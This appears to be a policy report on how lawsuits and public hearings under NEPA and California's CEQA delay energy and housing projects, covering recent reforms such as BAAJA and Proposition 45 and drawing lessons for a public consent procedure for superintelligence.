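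So federal permitting delays a solar developer by more than 27 months, but by less than the full five years or more. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, requires a further "notice to proceed" before construction, to check that the developer has plans for things like fire, erosion and weeds. It gave seven of 16 solar projects this notice within a month, but one project, Desert Harvest, waited 78 months. Fraas and colleagues don't establish how much of such a wait the bureau caused and how much was due to a developer still looking for money or a customer.

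### What the lawsuits did

Agencies and developers usually win these lawsuits. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found that they won nine of 11 federal cases against wind farms with completed reviews and 18 of 22 against solar projects with an environmental impact statement. District courts generally ruled within about a year, but plaintiffs appealed most of the time, and an appeal usually added at least two more years.

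Even so, the report concludes that lawsuits ended or helped end three projects and seriously delayed six others. The count of three is a little uncertain, because the case histories describe four. One of those, Imperial Valley Solar, lost its site after the Quechan Tribe won a temporary order against it, and a new owner moved the project to nearby farmland under another name. Another, Calico Solar, was canceled; its developer blamed market conditions, while other accounts also cite persistent opposition from environmental groups. The clearest case is Searchlight Wind in Nevada, where a federal judge required the government to redo its decision, its impact statement and its study of endangered species.

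Among projects that reached operation, those that had faced a lawsuit took an average of 41.2 months from federal approval, compared with 40.9 months for those that had not. These averages are similar because two large, opposite differences cancel out. Wind projects with lawsuits took about 16 months longer than wind projects without them, while solar projects with lawsuits took about 15 months less than solar projects without them.

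The solar projects that faced lawsuits probably moved faster because they were on the fast track, not because they were sued. Fast-track developers had to meet a deadline for federal money, which gave them reason to build quickly, and the same haste attracted lawsuits. Of the 12 solar projects that had an environmental impact statement and faced lawsuits, four were generating power before the appeals courts had finished with their cases. A fair test would compare each of these projects with an otherwise identical one that nobody sued, but no such project exists. The averages also leave out canceled projects, so they miss any lawsuit that stopped a project entirely. According to the report, its sample is too small for a meaningful statistical analysis of delay and termination.

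Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), an article on a trade site, credits Resources for the Future with finding that challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation and unchallenged ones took 38. It then applies the difference to a hypothetical 500-megawatt solar plant, whose owner would have $845 million tied up for 15 extra months. But the overall averages show no such gap, and challenged solar projects reached operation sooner than unchallenged ones.

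In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that favors faster permitting, reviewed a larger set of 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts had decided between 2013 and 2022. It found that agencies won about 80 percent of them. Joule Post reports that agencies won 71 percent of the cases about energy projects, yet litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

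The institute's 3.9-year figure covers the time from the publication of the agency's environmental study to the end of the appeal, and not all of that time is delay. It includes the weeks before anyone sues and time when a confident developer may already be building. The sample also excludes cases that ended in a district court, often within a year. A lawsuit can also overlap with other waits. If a wind farm needs four years to get a grid connection, a four-year lawsuit adds no delay unless lenders refuse to commit money while the case is open. Lenders often do refuse, so the true delay is somewhere between zero and 3.9 years, and for any particular project it depends mostly on financing.

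Lawsuits can change a project even when the government wins in court, so a high government win rate does not prove that they were harmless. Environmental groups lost a district court case over Panoche Valley, a California solar project, but could still appeal. The developer then agreed to make the project smaller, reportedly because more litigation could delay it further or lead to a ruling that would kill it. A table of court results would count this case as a government win, though the plaintiffs got much of what they wanted.

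### Delay that leaves no lawsuit behind

The fear of a lawsuit can change a project before anyone files one. Developers of two other California solar farms, Topaz and California Valley, agreed with national environmental groups to set aside land for wildlife, and those groups did not sue. (Local groups did sue, and settled.) Agencies also respond by writing studies they hope will survive a hostile judge. Bennon and Wilson note that state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements in the summer of 1971, most of them under 15 pages and only six over 85. By 2021, the statement for an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages. Counts of lawsuits leave out the time agencies spend on the extra pages.

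There seems to be a trade-off between delay from review and delay from litigation. Ruple and Race found that agencies which completed impact statements faster also faced more litigation. Bennon and Wilson found a similar pattern across industries. Energy projects, which rely more on private money, had shorter reviews than transport projects but more lawsuits and more cancellations, although a larger share of them were also completed. They suggest that private developers may knowingly accept a greater risk of litigation to get approval sooner, since waiting costs them more than it costs a state highway department. After the fast-track cases dwindled, developers and the bureau may have learned to negotiate earlier and to avoid sensitive sites. If so, they spent some of the time saved in court on work in the years before the official review period starts.

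Fraas and colleagues calculate that solar farms that went through NEPA review supplied only about 10 percent of the utility-scale solar capacity added from 2010 through 2023. For wind, the figure was 3.7 percent. Most solar and wind farms stand on private land and need no federal decision that would trigger a full review. These low shares could mean that NEPA wasn't a major obstacle to clean energy, or that developers never proposed projects on federal land because they dreaded the review. Fraas and colleagues mention the second possibility but couldn't test it. They also excluded proposals that never reached a final decision, so their averages leave out projects that developers abandoned during review.

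Both readings are probably partly true, but the first leaves out transmission lines. A wind farm on a private ranch still needs them, and long lines in the West almost always cross federal land. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to go from first plans to final federal approval in 2023. The wind farms waiting for it would count as unaffected by NEPA in the capacity figures.

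Grid connection is the other major source of delay, and it would exist without NEPA. A developer has to ask the grid operator to study a new plant's effect on the network, then often pay for upgrades. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by Joule Post, the connection queue held about 2,290 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage at the end of 2024, nearly twice the combined capacity of the country's existing power plants. Projects built between 2018 and 2024 typically took about four and a half years from connection request to operation. Fraas and colleagues tried to match these records with their own to see which wait mattered more for each project, but the two databases rarely used the same project names. Until someone matches them, no one can say confidently how many months NEPA adds to the typical project. The evidence supports the narrower claim that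 a minority of large projects lose years to review or litigation and a few never recover.

### Cape Wind and the people who sue

The most famous of those failures was Cape Wind, a plan for 130 turbines in Nantucket Sound, off Massachusetts, that Energy Management proposed in 2001. Offshore developers cannot avoid federal review by choosing private land. The Army Corps of Engineers published a draft impact statement in 2004. Congress then moved responsibility for offshore wind to the Interior Department, which started a new impact statement, and the government approved the project in April 2010. Opponents filed lawsuits within about two months.

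The project's opponents included a town, a tribe and the Alliance to Protect Nantucket Sound, a group that drew support from owners of expensive waterfront houses. Bill Koch, the group's chairman and a leading donor, owned an energy company and a house on the sound. In a 2013 interview, he described delay as part of the group's strategy. The developer won most of the rulings, but it missed a deadline to arrange its financing and begin construction, and in January 2015 the two utilities that had promised to buy its power canceled their contracts. In July 2016 a federal appeals court rejected most of the remaining claims but threw out the impact statement because the government hadn't obtained enough data about the seabed. The developer gave up its lease the next year.

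Cape Wind fits the critics' account of organized incumbents almost perfectly, which is a reason for caution. Its power was expensive, and it was the first project of its kind in the country, so agencies were inventing the procedure as they went. Vineyard Wind, planned for waters south of Martha's Vineyard, was subject to the same statute and also faced several lawsuits, but it won federal approval in May 2021 and delivered its first power in January 2024, while appeals were still pending.

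The typical plaintiff is different on land. Local or regional environmental groups and tribes brought 13 of the 22 cases against solar projects with an EIS, according to *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, and national groups joined or brought nine more. Local and regional groups also dominated the wind cases. They usually named individual members as co-plaintiffs, because federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show personal harm. Some plaintiffs had other interests, such as the labor organization that challenged the air permit of California's Casa Diablo geothermal project under state law. That case and the new permit that followed delayed the project by about seven years.

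In the Breakthrough Institute's appeals cases, nonprofit groups brought most of the challenges, and ten organizations accounted for about a third of the total. This shows that suing is a specialized activity, done by people who know the procedure and watch for the next decision. A list of plaintiffs doesn't identify who paid the lawyers or what those funders wanted, so it can't show how many local groups were fronts for a wealthy neighbor or a competitor. Tribes don't fit Fukuyama's sense of "incumbent" well, since many were defending burial grounds and sacred places against a government that had ignored them for most of its history.

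### The law after December 2026

Most of this evidence describes rules that no longer apply. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 made the first large change, giving agencies two years to finish an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment. It also limited most EISs to 150 pages, not counting appendices, and let a developer ask a judge to set a schedule if the agency runs late. Half the wind projects and a third of the solar projects that Fraas and colleagues studied would have missed the two-year deadline. An agency can also meet the deadline by delaying the start, which is easy when so much work happens before the formal notice.

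The Supreme Court made the second change in May 2025. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned the Utah railway with the 3,600-page statement. The line was to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network. A Colorado county and several environmental groups had persuaded an appeals court that the study should have examined the effects of extra drilling at one end of the line and extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion called for deference to agencies and held that an agency need not study separate projects that its decision might encourage. It added that a flaw in a study doesn't require a court to cancel the approval unless there is reason to think a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

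The third and largest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, 2026, the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, and President Trump signed it on December 3. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) listed renewable developers, manufacturers, the oil and gas industry and the AFL-CIO among its supporters, and many environmental advocates and several tribal groups among its opponents.

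By Joule Post's account, the act changes nearly every part of a NEPA lawsuit:

- A challenger has 150 days to file, where the general limit used to be six years.
- Only someone who raised the issue during the public comment period, and who alleges direct harm, may sue. This applies to projects whose comment period falls after the signing.
- A judge who finds a flaw can send the study back for correction but can't cancel the approval, and the project may go ahead in the meantime.
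- A possible NEPA violation is no longer enough for a preliminary injunction, the order that stops work while a case is pending.

The filing deadline may matter least, though it has attracted the most attention. In *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, plaintiffs filed 22 of 27 federal cases within 120 days of the decision they were challenging, and nearly all within 180. The lawsuits against Cape Wind began well inside the new limit and still took six years to finish. A short deadline helps lenders, who can be sure after five months that no new case is coming, but it doesn't affect cases already filed. The act also sends challenges directly to the appeals courts, which could save the year or so that a district court usually takes, though lawyers consulted for Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* weren't sure it would speed up results.

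The comment rule will probably exclude more amateurs than professional litigants, because professionals will always file a comment, while a rancher who learns about a transmission line when the surveyors arrive will have lost the chance to comment.

Project opponents lose their leverage mainly because of the limit on remedies. The developer at Panoche Valley settled because an appeal might have killed the project, and under the new rules a NEPA appeal couldn't do that. This is why the bill's opponents, such as Bookbinder, called it a repeal in effect. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, worries most about officials acting in bad faith. An agency that can build regardless of how the court rules has little reason to study carefully. The law professor Steve Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress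 Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, also criticized how Congress had acted, pointing out that the bill reached the Senate floor without a hearing, a markup or a committee report.

Federal agencies, like courts, can reopen an approval. In August 2025 the Interior Department ordered work to stop on Revolution Wind, an offshore project near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete and had all its federal permits. Construction restarted a month later under a judge's order. BAAJA makes it harder for agencies to revoke permits, a protection that Geman describes as a priority for renewable energy groups and Democrats. Vladeck objected that the same protection would make the current administration's permitting choices very difficult for a later one to undo.

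This record suggests that anyone judging a draft consent requirement should ask who can reopen an approval in court, and for how long. According to Bennon and Wilson, nobody in Congress's 1969 debates over NEPA mentioned judicial review of environmental studies. Besides a filing deadline, the answer has to cover who may sue, how quickly the courts must decide and whether development can continue while they do.

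Deciding whether work can continue during a lawsuit is harder for superintelligence than for a solar farm. If development could continue, as construction can under BAAJA, a company might finish the system before a court ruled that the public's approval had been unlawful, and sending the matter back for correction would then be pointless. If every lawsuit automatically stopped development, the side that lost a vote could delay it for three years or more, judging by the solar and wind cases, without winning in court.

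## How California's environmental law is used against housing

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) gives objectors more leverage over housing than federal law does. The act requires a study of environmental effects. Two court rulings, along with the low cost of suing and the high cost of delay, have let neighbors, unions and business rivals use that requirement to win concessions from developers.

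### From review to settlement

In Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in the Sierra Nevada, a group called Friends of Mammoth objected to condominiums and shops that a private company wanted to build. Mono County had granted the permits without an environmental report because it believed CEQA covered only the government's own projects. The group won in the California Supreme Court in September 1972. According to ESA, an environmental consulting firm, the decision extended the law to all projects that need discretionary permits, which officials can refuse or attach conditions to. After builders protested, the legislature gave private projects a 120-day reprieve, but it also wrote the court's interpretation into the statute.

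The "fair argument" standard comes from *No Oil v. City of Los Angeles* (1974), a dispute over test drilling in Pacific Palisades. Under this standard, if five acoustic engineers conclude that a new building will be quiet enough, but a sixth, hired by opponents, gives factual reasons for thinking it may not be, the city must prepare a full environmental impact report. Speculation doesn't count as evidence, but courts have accepted residents' first-hand accounts of nontechnical matters. In *Pocket Protectors v. City of Sacramento* (2004), an appeals court relied partly on neighbors' opinions of how a row of new houses would look.

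Once a full report exists, judges mostly defer to the agency on questions of fact. A cautious developer may pay for a report that the law might not require, to make the project's approval easier to defend. Most projects don't have a full report. But in 2015 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers, found that large cities took about two and a half years on average to approve housing that needed one.

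Suing is cheap by comparison. A resident doesn't have to show a financial loss, and can sue through an association with a new name and few members. The judge works from the agency's file, so there is no jury and there are usually no witnesses. Challengers can often recover their lawyers' fees if they win, and normally don't pay the other side's if they lose. Cities usually make developers promise to cover the city's defense, so a developer who loses may have to pay the city's and the challenger's lawyers as well as its own.

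Filing a lawsuit doesn't automatically stop construction, but lenders often withhold money, as they do with energy projects. If a court finds a violation, it can stop the whole project until the agency fixes the mistake, as the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 45* (2026) explains. A developer with $20 million tied up in land and plans at 8 percent interest loses $1.6 million for each year of delay. Winning a two-year case would cost that developer $3.2 million plus legal fees, so settling for less than $3.2 million would save money. Because the settlement depends mainly on the cost of delay, a weak lawsuit can bring in nearly as much as a strong one.

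### Student housing at Berkeley

People's Park, a block the University of California owns near its Berkeley campus, has been a site of protest since 1969. In September 2021, after completing a full environmental report, the university approved a $312 million plan to build housing there for about 1,100 students, along with apartments for formerly homeless people. Two local groups sued, arguing among other things that the university should have considered other sites and studied the noise students would make.

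A trial judge ruled for the university in July 2022. Construction crews arrived in early August, protesters stopped them, and an appeals court then ordered a halt while it considered the case. In February 2023 that court found the report inadequate on alternative sites and on noise, citing Berkeley's long history of loud student parties. That September, a new state law responded to the ruling. Noise from a housing project's residents no longer counts as an environmental effect under CEQA, and some university housing faces a looser requirement to study other sites. In June 2024 the California Supreme Court applied the new law and ruled for the university, and work resumed the next month.

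The project therefore lost almost two years after the first attempt to start construction. If building costs rose 5 percent a year during that time, the delay would have added about $32 million to the original price. CEQA did not cause all of the delay, since protesters tore down the fences before the appeals court intervened.

Another neighborhood group used CEQA to limit the number of students. In August 2021 a judge ordered the university to hold enrollment at the previous year's level until it had studied the effects of growth. The university said it would have to offer about 3,000 fewer places and would lose at least $57 million in tuition. In March 2022 the state supreme court refused to lift the order, but the legislature overrode the order within two weeks.

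Both disputes ended with a special law, much as Congress had passed one for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. A university with more than 40,000 students can get the legislature's attention more easily than the builder of a 40-unit apartment block, who usually can't and so has more reason to settle. Berkeley is good evidence of what the procedure allows, but it was unusual in involving a famous park and a public university as the developer.

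### Counting the lawsuits

Jennifer Hernandez, a land-use lawyer at Holland & Knight who often represents developers, has done the most to count these cases. Anyone who files a CEQA lawsuit must send a copy to the state attorney general, so Hernandez and colleagues could collect the filings and classify them by project and plaintiff. Their first study, *In the Name of the Environment* (2015), covered roughly 600 lawsuits from 2010 through 2012. About 80 percent of the lawsuits against construction projects involved infill, meaning land in already developed areas. Established environmental groups brought only 13 percent of the lawsuits, while individuals and local associations, most with no record of environmental work, brought 64 percent.

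In a later count, Hernandez found that lawsuits filed in 2020 challenged about 48,000 homes, close to half of what California builds in a year. The filings don't show how the cases ended, so this figure doesn't tell us how many homes were blocked. Politicians and journalists have repeated it widely, however, and many people take it to mean that CEQA blocks half of the state's housing. The comparison with one year's construction also exaggerates the share of housing challenged, because a single plan for a new community may contain thousands of homes that would take 20 years to build. The 80 percent figure for infill needs to be compared with infill's share of all proposed buildings. If that share were also 80 percent, objectors would not be singling infill out.

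The consulting firm BAE Urban Economics reached a much lower figure in *CEQA in the 21st Century* (2016), a report for an environmental foundation. It estimated that opponents challenged 0.7 percent of reviewed projects in court, not counting exempt projects. The estimate covers waterworks and road repairs as well as housing, so it can't show how often apartment buildings end up in court. Researchers at Berkeley and Columbia, including Moira O'Neill and Eric Biber, studied housing approvals in certain cities and found lawsuits against only a few percent of projects.

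As with NEPA, much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. For example, if 97 approved projects have 20 homes each and three have 600 each, opponents who sue over only the three large ones challenge 3 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the homes. Neither figure measures how many homes the lawsuits prevented.

The counts also miss the concessions developers make and the buildings they never propose for fear of a lawsuit. Hernandez's numbers better show who sues and over what, while the low rates are better evidence that most projects face no lawsuit. Neither shows how much housing the threat of a lawsuit prevents.

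### Unions, rivals and neighbors

Some plaintiffs sue for reasons other than protecting the environment. The law firm Pillsbury gives the example of a gas station owner in San Jose who sued to stop the station across the street from expanding. It also describes unions that sue to make developers hire unionized workers. A union can file an objection about air quality, negotiate a labor agreement and then withdraw the objection, even if the agreement does nothing to make the air cleaner. These plaintiffs may still have found a real flaw in the environmental study, which is one reason courts seldom dismiss a case because of the plaintiff's motive.

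In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), makers and distributors of plastic bags used CEQA to challenge a city's ban on the bags, arguing that shoppers would switch to paper, which also harms the environment. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument but held that the companies had the right to sue. A stricter rule on who can sue might have excluded them, but it would also have encouraged developers to question the sincerity of environmental groups that brought cases.

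Defenders of CEQA answer that bargaining often produces changes that reduce a project's harm. In 2021 environmental groups settled with the developer of an enormous warehouse complex in Moreno Valley for up to $47 million, much of it for electric vehicles and other ways to cut pollution. The planning newsletter CP&DR (2025) reported the end of a 14-year dispute in which conservationists had fought a resort near Lake Tahoe, partly through CEQA. The resort's owner, Alterra, agreed to cut the number of bedrooms from 1,493 to 896, abandon an indoor water park and protect public access to a canyon.

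These are substantial gains, but conservation near Lake Tahoe is close to what CEQA was for, and removing bedrooms from a resort doesn't worsen a housing shortage. A similar cut to a city apartment building would leave people to find homes elsewhere, perhaps farther from work, and they would have no seat in the negotiation. (Research on who attends housing hearings suggests they would be underrepresented there as well.)

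### Housing without the review

In *Does Discretion Delay Development?* (2023), Manville and colleagues tested whether housing projects move faster when they escape CEQA and discretionary approval. They compared apartment buildings in Los Angeles permitted by right with others that had needed discretionary approval. After adjusting for differences in the projects and their neighborhoods, they found that the by-right buildings got their permits in about 28 percent less time, with less variation in waiting times.

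This is better evidence than a list of lawsuits because it includes delays that never reached a court. But it doesn't show that CEQA accounts for the 28 percent, since by-right approval also removes hearings and negotiations with city planners. Developers may have kept simple buildings small enough to qualify, and the statistical adjustment may not have captured every difference. The comparison also leaves out buildings that never got a permit, so the full effect could be larger.

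Faster approval should also mean more homes. Stuart Gabriel and Edward Kung studied apartment projects in Los Angeles from 2010 to 2022 and estimated that cutting approval times and their uncertainty by 25 percent would raise the rate of housing production by about 12 percent. The estimate rises to 33 percent if it includes projects that developers would start because of the change, but that figure relies more on assumptions about how developers respond.

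Los Angeles has since moved most of its new proposals to lighter review. Los Angeles City Planning's *Citywide Housing Incentive Program One‑Year Report* (2026) counts 137 projects filed between February 2025 and February 2026 under a program that lets developers build more if they include affordable homes. Officials handled 91 percent of them by checking them against written rules. The other 13 still needed discretionary approval and contained about 26 percent of the homes, so large buildings remained much more likely to need it than small ones. The report does not compare approval times, and many of the projects had not yet received a decision.

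Since 2018, a state law called SB 35 has required cities that fall behind on their housing targets to approve apartment buildings that meet written standards, without CEQA review. Christopher reported in August 2026 that cities had used the law to approve 27,961 homes (*Almost nowhere in California is building enough housing. Here's why*). That is roughly 3,300 homes a year in a state that builds just over 100,000, and some of the approved homes may never be built.

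SB 35 removed environmental review but also required developers to include affordable homes and pay higher wages. Private builders told the state that this works only in neighborhoods with very high rents. The law's results therefore show that removing CEQA review is not enough to cause a building boom. A critic of the vetocracy argument might conclude that review was never the main obstacle, but the results don't show what would have happened if lawmakers had removed it without adding conditions.

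California's rules for accessory dwelling units, the small second homes that owners build in backyards and garages, had a much greater effect. Cities permitted about a thousand of these units in 2016 and more than 20,000 a year by 2022. They made up about 30 percent of the state's housing production in 2025, according to *Notes from the California Infill Summit* (Hogan 2026). Hogan, an architect, reports that housing advocates at the summit credited a combination of looser zoning, simpler review and limits on fees. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but together with the results of SB 35, the increase suggests that faster approval matters most when a project is also legal and affordable to build.

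### The 2025 exemptions

In June 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom threatened to block the state budget unless the legislature limited CEQA, according to CalMatters (2025). Lawmakers passed two bills on the last day of the fiscal year. AB 130 exempts most infill housing that complies with local planning rules. The law firm Cox Castle notes that the site can be up to 20 acres and that there is no cap on the number of homes. Unlike SB 35, the exemption doesn't require any of the homes to be affordable. SB 131 covers housing that meets all but one of the conditions for an exemption. The city then has to study only the condition that the project fails, according to CEB's *From Environmental Review to Threshold Fights* (2026).

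The legislature changed the bills at the last minute to soften opposition from construction unions. Burke, Williams & Sorensen, another law firm, reports that AB 130 sets wage and workforce rules for exempt buildings over 85 feet tall and some others. The statute now includes some of the wage terms that a union once had to sue a developer to get. It also includes environmental protections that used to be negotiated. *AB 130 Explained* (Halligan, 2025) describes how the law makes some of the usual CEQA mitigation a fixed condition of approval, such as requiring air filters and banning balconies in homes within 500 feet of a freeway. These rules weaken the argument that the public must choose between lawsuits and unprotected residents.

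Getting the exemption can still take about five months. Tribes get 60 days to request a consultation and up to 60 more to complete it, according to San Mateo County's summary for applicants, and the agency must then decide within 30 days. Farella Braun + Martel's *Risks Remain For Housing Developers After Recent CEQA Reforms* warned that the consultation and the rules on cleaning up contaminated land could reduce the exemption's benefit. Nixon Peabody's *California’s AB 130 shapes CEQA exemptions, faster pathways to infill housing* (2026) reports that developers were already using the exemption and predicts that opponents will start fighting over which projects qualify.

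By late 2026 there was little evidence of how much difference AB 130 and SB 131 had made. A spokesperson for the state housing department told Christopher that the CEQA exemption and another recent law, on taller buildings near transit, had helped advance projects with "thousands of proposed homes". That figure doesn't separate the effects of the two laws or count finished buildings. The state granted permits for 101,546 homes in 2024, the year before the exemptions, down from 120,780 in 2022, according to census figures in CalMatters (2025). Comparing later totals with these would be a poor test on its own, because interest rates and construction costs also changed. A better test would compare approval times and lawsuits for projects that just qualify for the exemption with those that just miss it.

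In some places, CEQA was never the main obstacle to housing. Davis Vanguard's *Big Wins for CEQA Reform and Transit Housing* (2025) argues that the new exemptions may do little in Davis, a university town near Sacramento, because voters there must approve development on farmland at the city's edge. This rule does require public consent, though for a much smaller decision than superintelligence. Between 2005 and 2022, Davis voters rejected five proposals and approved two. Rejection was not always final, since one of the approved proposals was a revised plan for student apartments that voters had turned down in 2016.

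### Proposition 45

Californians also voted on CEQA itself. Rutan & Tucker's *CEQA Reform Qualifies for the Ballot* (2026) reported in June that a measure sponsored by the California Chamber of Commerce had qualified for the November 2026 election. Proposition 45 would have given agencies 365 business days to finish a full report on an "essential" project, including housing, water, broadband and transit, and given courts 270 days to resolve a lawsuit. A judge who found a mistake could have stopped only the part of the project affected by the mistake. Developers could have limited the study to one alternative instead of the several the law now requires.

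Voters rejected the measure by 55.7 percent to 44.3 percent, with about 76 percent of the votes counted, according to *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026). Supporters had spent $41 million and opponents $30 million.

The defeat of Proposition 45 doesn't clearly show how voters view lawsuits against housing. Most infill housing was already exempt, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026) attacked the measure for helping freeways, dams and data centers. Christopher's *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?* (2026) found that several groups that usually campaign for more homes had stayed neutral or opposed it, mainly because they feared it would encourage sprawl.

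Even so, the vote complicates Fukuyama's account, in which vetoes block what electoral majorities want, because here a majority chose to keep the veto. Sixteen days later, the U.S. Senate passed comparable limits on NEPA lawsuits, so the public and its elected representatives may disagree about how much obstruction to tolerate.

### What an objector can gain

California has tried to screen out lawsuits meant to delay affordable housing. In 2021 the city of Livermore approved 130 apartments for people with low incomes, and a group called Save Livermore Downtown sued. The judge rejected its case and ordered it to post a $500,000 bond, under a law that lets developers of such housing ask for a bond when a lawsuit is brought in bad faith or to cause delay. The bond made obstruction riskier, but the developer still had to wait for an appeals court, which upheld both decisions in December 2022,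 about a year and a half after the group sued.

Judging objectors' motives is slow and uncertain, so someone drafting a consent requirement for superintelligence would do better to limit what objectors can gain. If an AI company could challenge the notice for a vote on a rival's system, it might drop the case in exchange for computing power or a share of the technology. A union might drop its case in exchange for a promise about jobs. Either could settle in private without making the public any safer. The drafter could confine challenges to flaws that might have changed the vote, forbid payments for withdrawing a challenge, and require every settlement to be published. The drafter would still need to check whether objectors could use any remaining stage of the procedure for a purpose it was not written to serve.

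## Who speaks at public hearings, and whom they represent

In much of the United States, a housing project that needs special permission goes before a local board at a public hearing, where anyone may speak. Objecting there is easier than suing, since it takes a free evening and no lawyer. Even so, researchers have found that speakers are older than other voters and more likely to own their homes. In Massachusetts, they were also far more hostile to new housing than the electorate seems to be.

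### The Massachusetts minutes

Massachusetts requires public boards to keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record the name and address of everyone who speaks. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used these minutes to study planning and zoning hearings in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017. They kept only hearings on projects with more than one home, recorded whether each speaker was for or against, and looked the speakers up in the state's voter file. They found 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers in the file. Those 2,580 were about one in every 630 registered voters.

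For a much larger study, *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, Martin and Venugopal (2026) used software to transcribe more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 California cities and matched over 100,000 speakers to voter records. The table compares speakers with other registered voters, except for the Massachusetts homeowner figures, which cover only the town of Arlington and compare speakers with all residents.

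| | Massachusetts speakers | Massachusetts others | California speakers | California others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 58.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 43% | 51% | 48% | 53% |
| Homeowners | 78% | 61% | 74% | 70% |
| White, not Hispanic | not measured | not measured | 62% | 46% |

The Massachusetts speakers had also been registered at the same address for about 17 years, compared with 12 for other voters. They voted in half of all elections, almost twice the usual rate. Party affiliation made no difference to who turned up.

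Of the Massachusetts comments, 63 percent opposed the project under discussion and 14.6 percent supported it. To find out whether the wider public agreed, Einstein and colleagues used a 2010 referendum on Chapter 40B, a state law that lets developers bypass local zoning in towns with little affordable housing if some of their units are affordable. Voters in the towns they studied voted to keep the law by 56 percent to 44. Even in Cambridge, where 80 percent voted to keep it, only 40 percent of hearing comments supported the project.

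This comparison probably overstates how unrepresentative the speakers' opinions were. A voter can consistently support affordable housing in general and dislike a particular building next door. The boards also never saw projects with by-right approval, which may have been the least contentious ones. But a hearing this lopsided doesn't require an extreme difference in motivation. If the town was split 56 to 44 in favor, opponents would only need to be about five and a half times as likely as supporters to speak for the comments to run four to one against.

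The Massachusetts data suggest that getting more young people and women to attend would not make hearings much less hostile. Among those who spoke, age did not predict opposition, and women were somewhat less likely than men to support a project. A hearing with a representative mix of ages and sexes could have been just as hostile, because the speakers would still have been people who cared enough about the project to come.

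Martin and Venugopal found more support for development in California. They had a language model rate comments on land use, and it classed 24,516 as clearly in favor and 13,145 as clearly against. This is partly because they counted developers and their representatives as members of the public. City councils also handle different matters from zoning boards, and California has well-organized groups that send people to speak for housing. The age and property gaps have now appeared in two states, but the overwhelming opposition may depend on the place and the type of meeting.

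### Moving the meeting online

Public meetings moved online during the pandemic, which should have made it easier for parents and shift workers who can't spend a weeknight at town hall to speak. *Still Muted*, a 2023 follow-up by Einstein and colleagues, matched speakers at online meetings to administrative records and found that they were about as unrepresentative as those who had come in person and opposed new housing just as overwhelmingly.

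Martin and Venugopal studied cities that stopped taking comments by video or telephone. They estimate that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers by about two per meeting, though the estimate is uncertain enough that it may have had no effect. The overall mix of speakers did not clearly change. In cities where speakers had been relatively old, their average age fell by 3.6 years, probably because people who found travel hard dropped out. In cities with younger speakers, the average age seems to have risen. Remote access may therefore have helped older people take part in some cities and younger people in others.

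Higher attendance doesn't solve the problem either. The California cities with the most speakers per voter had larger age gaps than the others. About a quarter of speakers spoke at more than one meeting, and they made 62 percent of all appearances.

### Why opponents turn up

The usual explanation is that a new building harms a few people a lot and helps many people a little. Suppose an apartment block costs each of 20 neighbors $5,000 in lost parking, light and quiet, and saves each of 50,000 renters across the city $4 in rent. The renters gain $200,000 in total and the neighbors lose $100,000, so the city is better off. But few renters would spend an evening at a hearing for $4, and most will never learn that the building affected their rent.

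The people who would gain most from a new building are its future residents, who don't yet know they will live there. Many live in another town and can't vote for the officials who will decide. The developer is often the only person at the hearing who speaks for them, and everyone there knows the developer stands to make money.

Owning property also seems to make people more active in local politics. *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?* (Yoder, 2020) combined deeds, voter files, donation records and council minutes from California and Texas. Steelman's summary for the American Political Science Association, *Does becoming a property owner motivate individuals to participate differently in local politics?*, reports that the data cover 3.5 million people and that residents of Palo Alto became almost twice as likely to speak at a council meeting after buying property.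 Following people through a purchase is better than comparing owners with renters, who differ in many other ways. But people often buy a home when they have children or decide to stay in an area, and either could also draw them into local politics.

Some of the imbalance comes from the rules. Massachusetts towns mail notice of a hearing to nearby property owners, so a landlord who lives elsewhere gets a letter and the tenant next door to the site doesn't. That rule would be easy to change, but public attitudes may be harder. In a survey of 13,619 people in 57 cities, de Benedictis-Kessner, Einstein and Palmer found that people prefer to hear from homeowners and longtime residents. Telling respondents about the unequal participation made them only slightly more willing to hear from a renter.

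### Whether speaking changes the decision

Unrepresentative hearings matter more if officials act on what they hear. The political scientist Alexander Sahn has compared comments at San Francisco's Planning Commission with the commission's votes. An early version of his study covered 963 hearings between 1998 and 2022, according to *Stacking the Deck* (2022), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. The later version used about 42,500 comments, according to the same group's *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024). People who lived close to a project were more likely to comment, especially against it. Projects with more favorable comments were more likely to win approval, and the commission's decisions matched the views of white speakers and neighborhood groups more closely than those of others.

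The study doesn't establish that the comments caused the votes. An ugly or badly planned building would attract objections and might be rejected even without them. Sahn said in an Abundance Podcast interview, *Alexander Sahn on Exclusionary Zoning*, that the commission rarely blocks a project outright and more often slows it down or extracts changes. Developers know this and negotiate with likely opponents before they apply, so much of the public's influence never appears in the minutes.

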